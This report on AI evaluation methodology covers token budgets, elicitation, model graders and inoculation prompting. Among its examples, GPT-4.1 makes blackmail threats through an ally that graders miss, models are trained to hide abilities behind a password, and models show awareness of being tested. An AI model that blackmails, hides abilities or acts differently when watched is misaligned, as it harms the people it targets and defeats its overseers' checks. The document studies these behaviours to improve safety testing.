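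Even updating a test's software can change which model scores higher. When Anthropic revised its version of a virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. This didn't affect the safety conclusion, because all four scores were far above the human experts' average of 0.221. A shift of that size would matter more near a threshold, as on another virology task where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

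### How much better elicitation adds

The number of tokens a model may use is the best-measured part of elicitation and one of the simplest. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly.

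| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

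The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The small gains in software are partly due to the high starting budgets. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because most of the 25 per cent gain comes before the top of the usual range. An estimate of how much elicitation adds therefore means little unless the baseline is also reported.

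The effect is larger in AISI's tests of hacking skills. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the past year's trend about 60 per cent steeper, so a low budget can understate the rate of progress as well as current ability. AISI knew when it set the lower limit that it would understate what models could do, but explains that without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

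An attacker wouldn't need to be good at prompting to benefit from a larger token budget. In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Evaluators can therefore correct a good part of their underestimate of what agents can do by allowing more tokens. This result doesn't measure the gain from better wording, and McFadyen and colleagues did not search for the best prompt for each model.

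On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised success by 25.2 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. The result with feedback is a better guide to hacking than to biology, because an attacker trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, while someone designing a pathogen doesn't. Even the result without feedback overstates how well a real user would do. It counts a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, but a real user would have to pick one.

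Evaluators can't rule out that a better prompt exists, but they can test their methods on a model whose abilities they know. *The Elicitation Game* does this with models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If an evaluator's methods can't recover a deliberately hidden ability, their failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Success is less informative, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to uncover than one for which nobody has yet found the right prompt.

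### When a model does the grading

Safety tests can produce more transcripts than people can read, so evaluators often have another model grade them. The grader also needs a prompt, and the wording of that prompt determines what counts as bad behaviour. Evaluators tend to write a version, check what it flags and revise it, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as an iterative loop of design and validation. It makes sense to validate the final wording on transcripts that nobody used to revise it, for the same reason that METR separates practice tasks from test tasks.

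If an evaluation defines unsafe behavior too narrowly, a change of prompt can look like an improvement in safety. *Prism*, a project that uses Claude Code to study evaluations, examined the blackmail test mentioned earlier. Small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to use more indirect methods, such as asking an ally to make the threat. The test's graders missed these because they counted only cases in which the model mentioned its leverage in an email to the victim. Anyone who compared the prompts by score alone might have concluded that the changes made the model less likely to blackmail.

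A grading scale can also combine two questions in one number. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports an "evaluation awareness" score of 6 or higher in 43 per cent of test transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the wording makes this figure hard to interpret. A score of 6 requires both internal signs that the model treats the situation as a test and a link between those signs and something it chose to do. A transcript with clear signs but no such link scores between 2 and 5, the same range as one with weak signs.

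The share of transcripts in which the model recognised a test could therefore be well above 43 per cent. A grader's judgement that awareness was linked to a choice also does not show that the model would have chosen differently without it. Testing that would require running the same scenarios with the awareness suppressed. Scoring awareness separately from its link to a choice would at least make it possible to estimate how often the model recognised a test.

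Measuring how much wording matters would take fairly little work. An evaluator could take 300 human-labelled transcripts, write five reasonable versions of the grading prompt, and run each version several times. If verdicts differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version, the wording is affecting the result, and the labels show which version agrees best with human judgment. The two judge models in *Harness-IF* often disagreed, which is a reason not to assume that a change of wording has no effect. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a statistical framework, published in July 2025, for assessing how reliable such graders are.

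### An odd wording that works in training

Inoculation prompting means giving a model an instruction such as "be evil" while training it. In October 2025, two papers reported controlled experiments in which this kind of instruction made models behave better afterwards, even though it sounds like a bad idea or, at best, a superstition about prompts.

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To address this with inoculation prompting, developers keep the examples but add an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to become one that gives them unprompted.

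Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three narrow datasets that cause emergent misalignment. This one general sentence almost completely prevented the wider misbehaviour, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. They also found that inoculation could protect against backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

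In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique in four settings. Models learned less of the unwanted behaviour, without a substantial loss in learning useful skills. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training were better at preventing models from learning it when used during training. This is good evidence that the content of the instruction matters, because the mere presence of extra text wouldn't explain the difference between prompts. It also gives developers a way to compare wordings before they pay for a training run, which popular prompting tips seldom offer.

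The effect depends on details of the training as well as the wording. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) drew each instruction at random from a small set, which had three versions in the main experiments. It also trained the model to predict the whole conversation, including the instruction, whereas Tan and colleagues used an OpenAI service that trains only on the assistant's replies. Training on the whole conversation made inoculation suppress other traits in the same data more strongly. A developer who copied the instruction but not the training method might therefore get a different result.

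These results are not a reason to put the sentence in a context file. The technique works because the instruction is included during training and left out during use, and an agent that receives it at work may follow it. But the results do show that an instruction can sound absurd and still have a large, repeatable effect, so sounding strange is a poor reason to dismiss a tip without testing it.

### What a single transcript can contribute

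Alignment researchers also share observations in forum posts and individual transcripts. These anecdotes can give early warning of a behaviour and suggest what to test, but they can't show how common the behaviour is or what causes it.

In one run described in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's researcher wondered whether the model has a strong drive to tick items off a list. But Claude Code prompts the model to keep to-do lists on long tasks, so the harness could be responsible. Running the task many times with and without that prompt would help separate the two explanations.

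METR usually measures models with two general-purpose harnesses of its own. In the same post, it tested a common belief among its readers that Claude Code and Codex would do much better because their makers had put so much work into them. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither model's time horizon differed significantly from its result in METR's harness. When METR resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples and Codex in 14.5 per cent.

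The belief could still be right about everyday work, where a person answers questions and corrects the agent. METR's tasks had no user, yet GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more. METR also thinks small changes to how it ran the two products could moderately improve their results. But *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly found that the choice of harness changed a model's pass rate by no more than 8 points, and most of the differences could have been chance. However, the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, which could affect measured capability under a tight token limit.

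Other early observations have held up better, including the discovery of step-by-step prompting. In March 2026, AISI published measurements suggesting that modest token limits made models look less capable at cybersecurity than they were. Those measurements covered only one kind of task, but later tests found the same pattern in mathematics and expert questions, though not in medical ones.

### What a safety claim should record

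A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is hard to assess without a record of how the evaluators looked for it.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and any safeguards removed | A version without refusals may also reason differently |
| The full prompt and the grader's instructions | Together they determine what the model tries and what counts as success |
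| The harness, tools and permissions | A harness may add long instructions of its own |
| The token budget, number of attempts and feedback | Readers need to know whether the score was still rising when the test stopped |
| The number of tasks and runs, including excluded runs | A few lucky or discarded runs can change a small test |
| How the prompt was chosen, including rejected versions | Ten attempts at a good prompt are better evidence than one |

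McFadyen and colleagues go further on budgets and ask evaluators to show how performance changes with the amount of compute, as a curve, instead of reporting a single score. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluations, notes that tests of agents raise extra questions about reliability, harness design and the isolated environment the agent runs in, and refers readers to more specialised guidance on these.

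The harness affects tests of behaviour as well as tests of ability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions about what it would do are poor evidence of how an agent built on it will act. The agent receives different inputs, takes actions instead of choosing answers, and interacts with its surroundings over many steps. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, but a safety claim based on a questionnaire should at least not be extended to agents without further testing.

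The last row of the table is probably the hardest to standardise. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering evaluations in advance. If finding the best prompt is part of the job, evaluators can't specify that prompt in advance, but they can specify how many prompts they will try, on which practice tasks, and when they will stop. The right amount of effort depends on whom the test is meant to represent, and is much lower for a curious amateur than for a well-funded team.

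Some of these details may be too dangerous to publish, or may spoil the test if they end up in training data. An outside reviewer could still see them in confidence. METR's guidelines suggest that a third party read the transcripts and check how the evaluators classified failures, and that a second team try to beat the score. Outside evaluators aren't always that independent. For its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the model's expected capabilities.

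With such a record, evaluators can replace "the model can't do this" with a more limited claim, such as that one version of the model failed all 12 tasks in five runs each, with 50 million tokens per run and the prompt that had worked best out of 20 on separate tasks. Even if those 60 runs were independent, the true success rate with that set-up could still be as high as 5 per cent. Repeated runs of the same tasks provide less evidence than independent runs, so the rate could be higher still.
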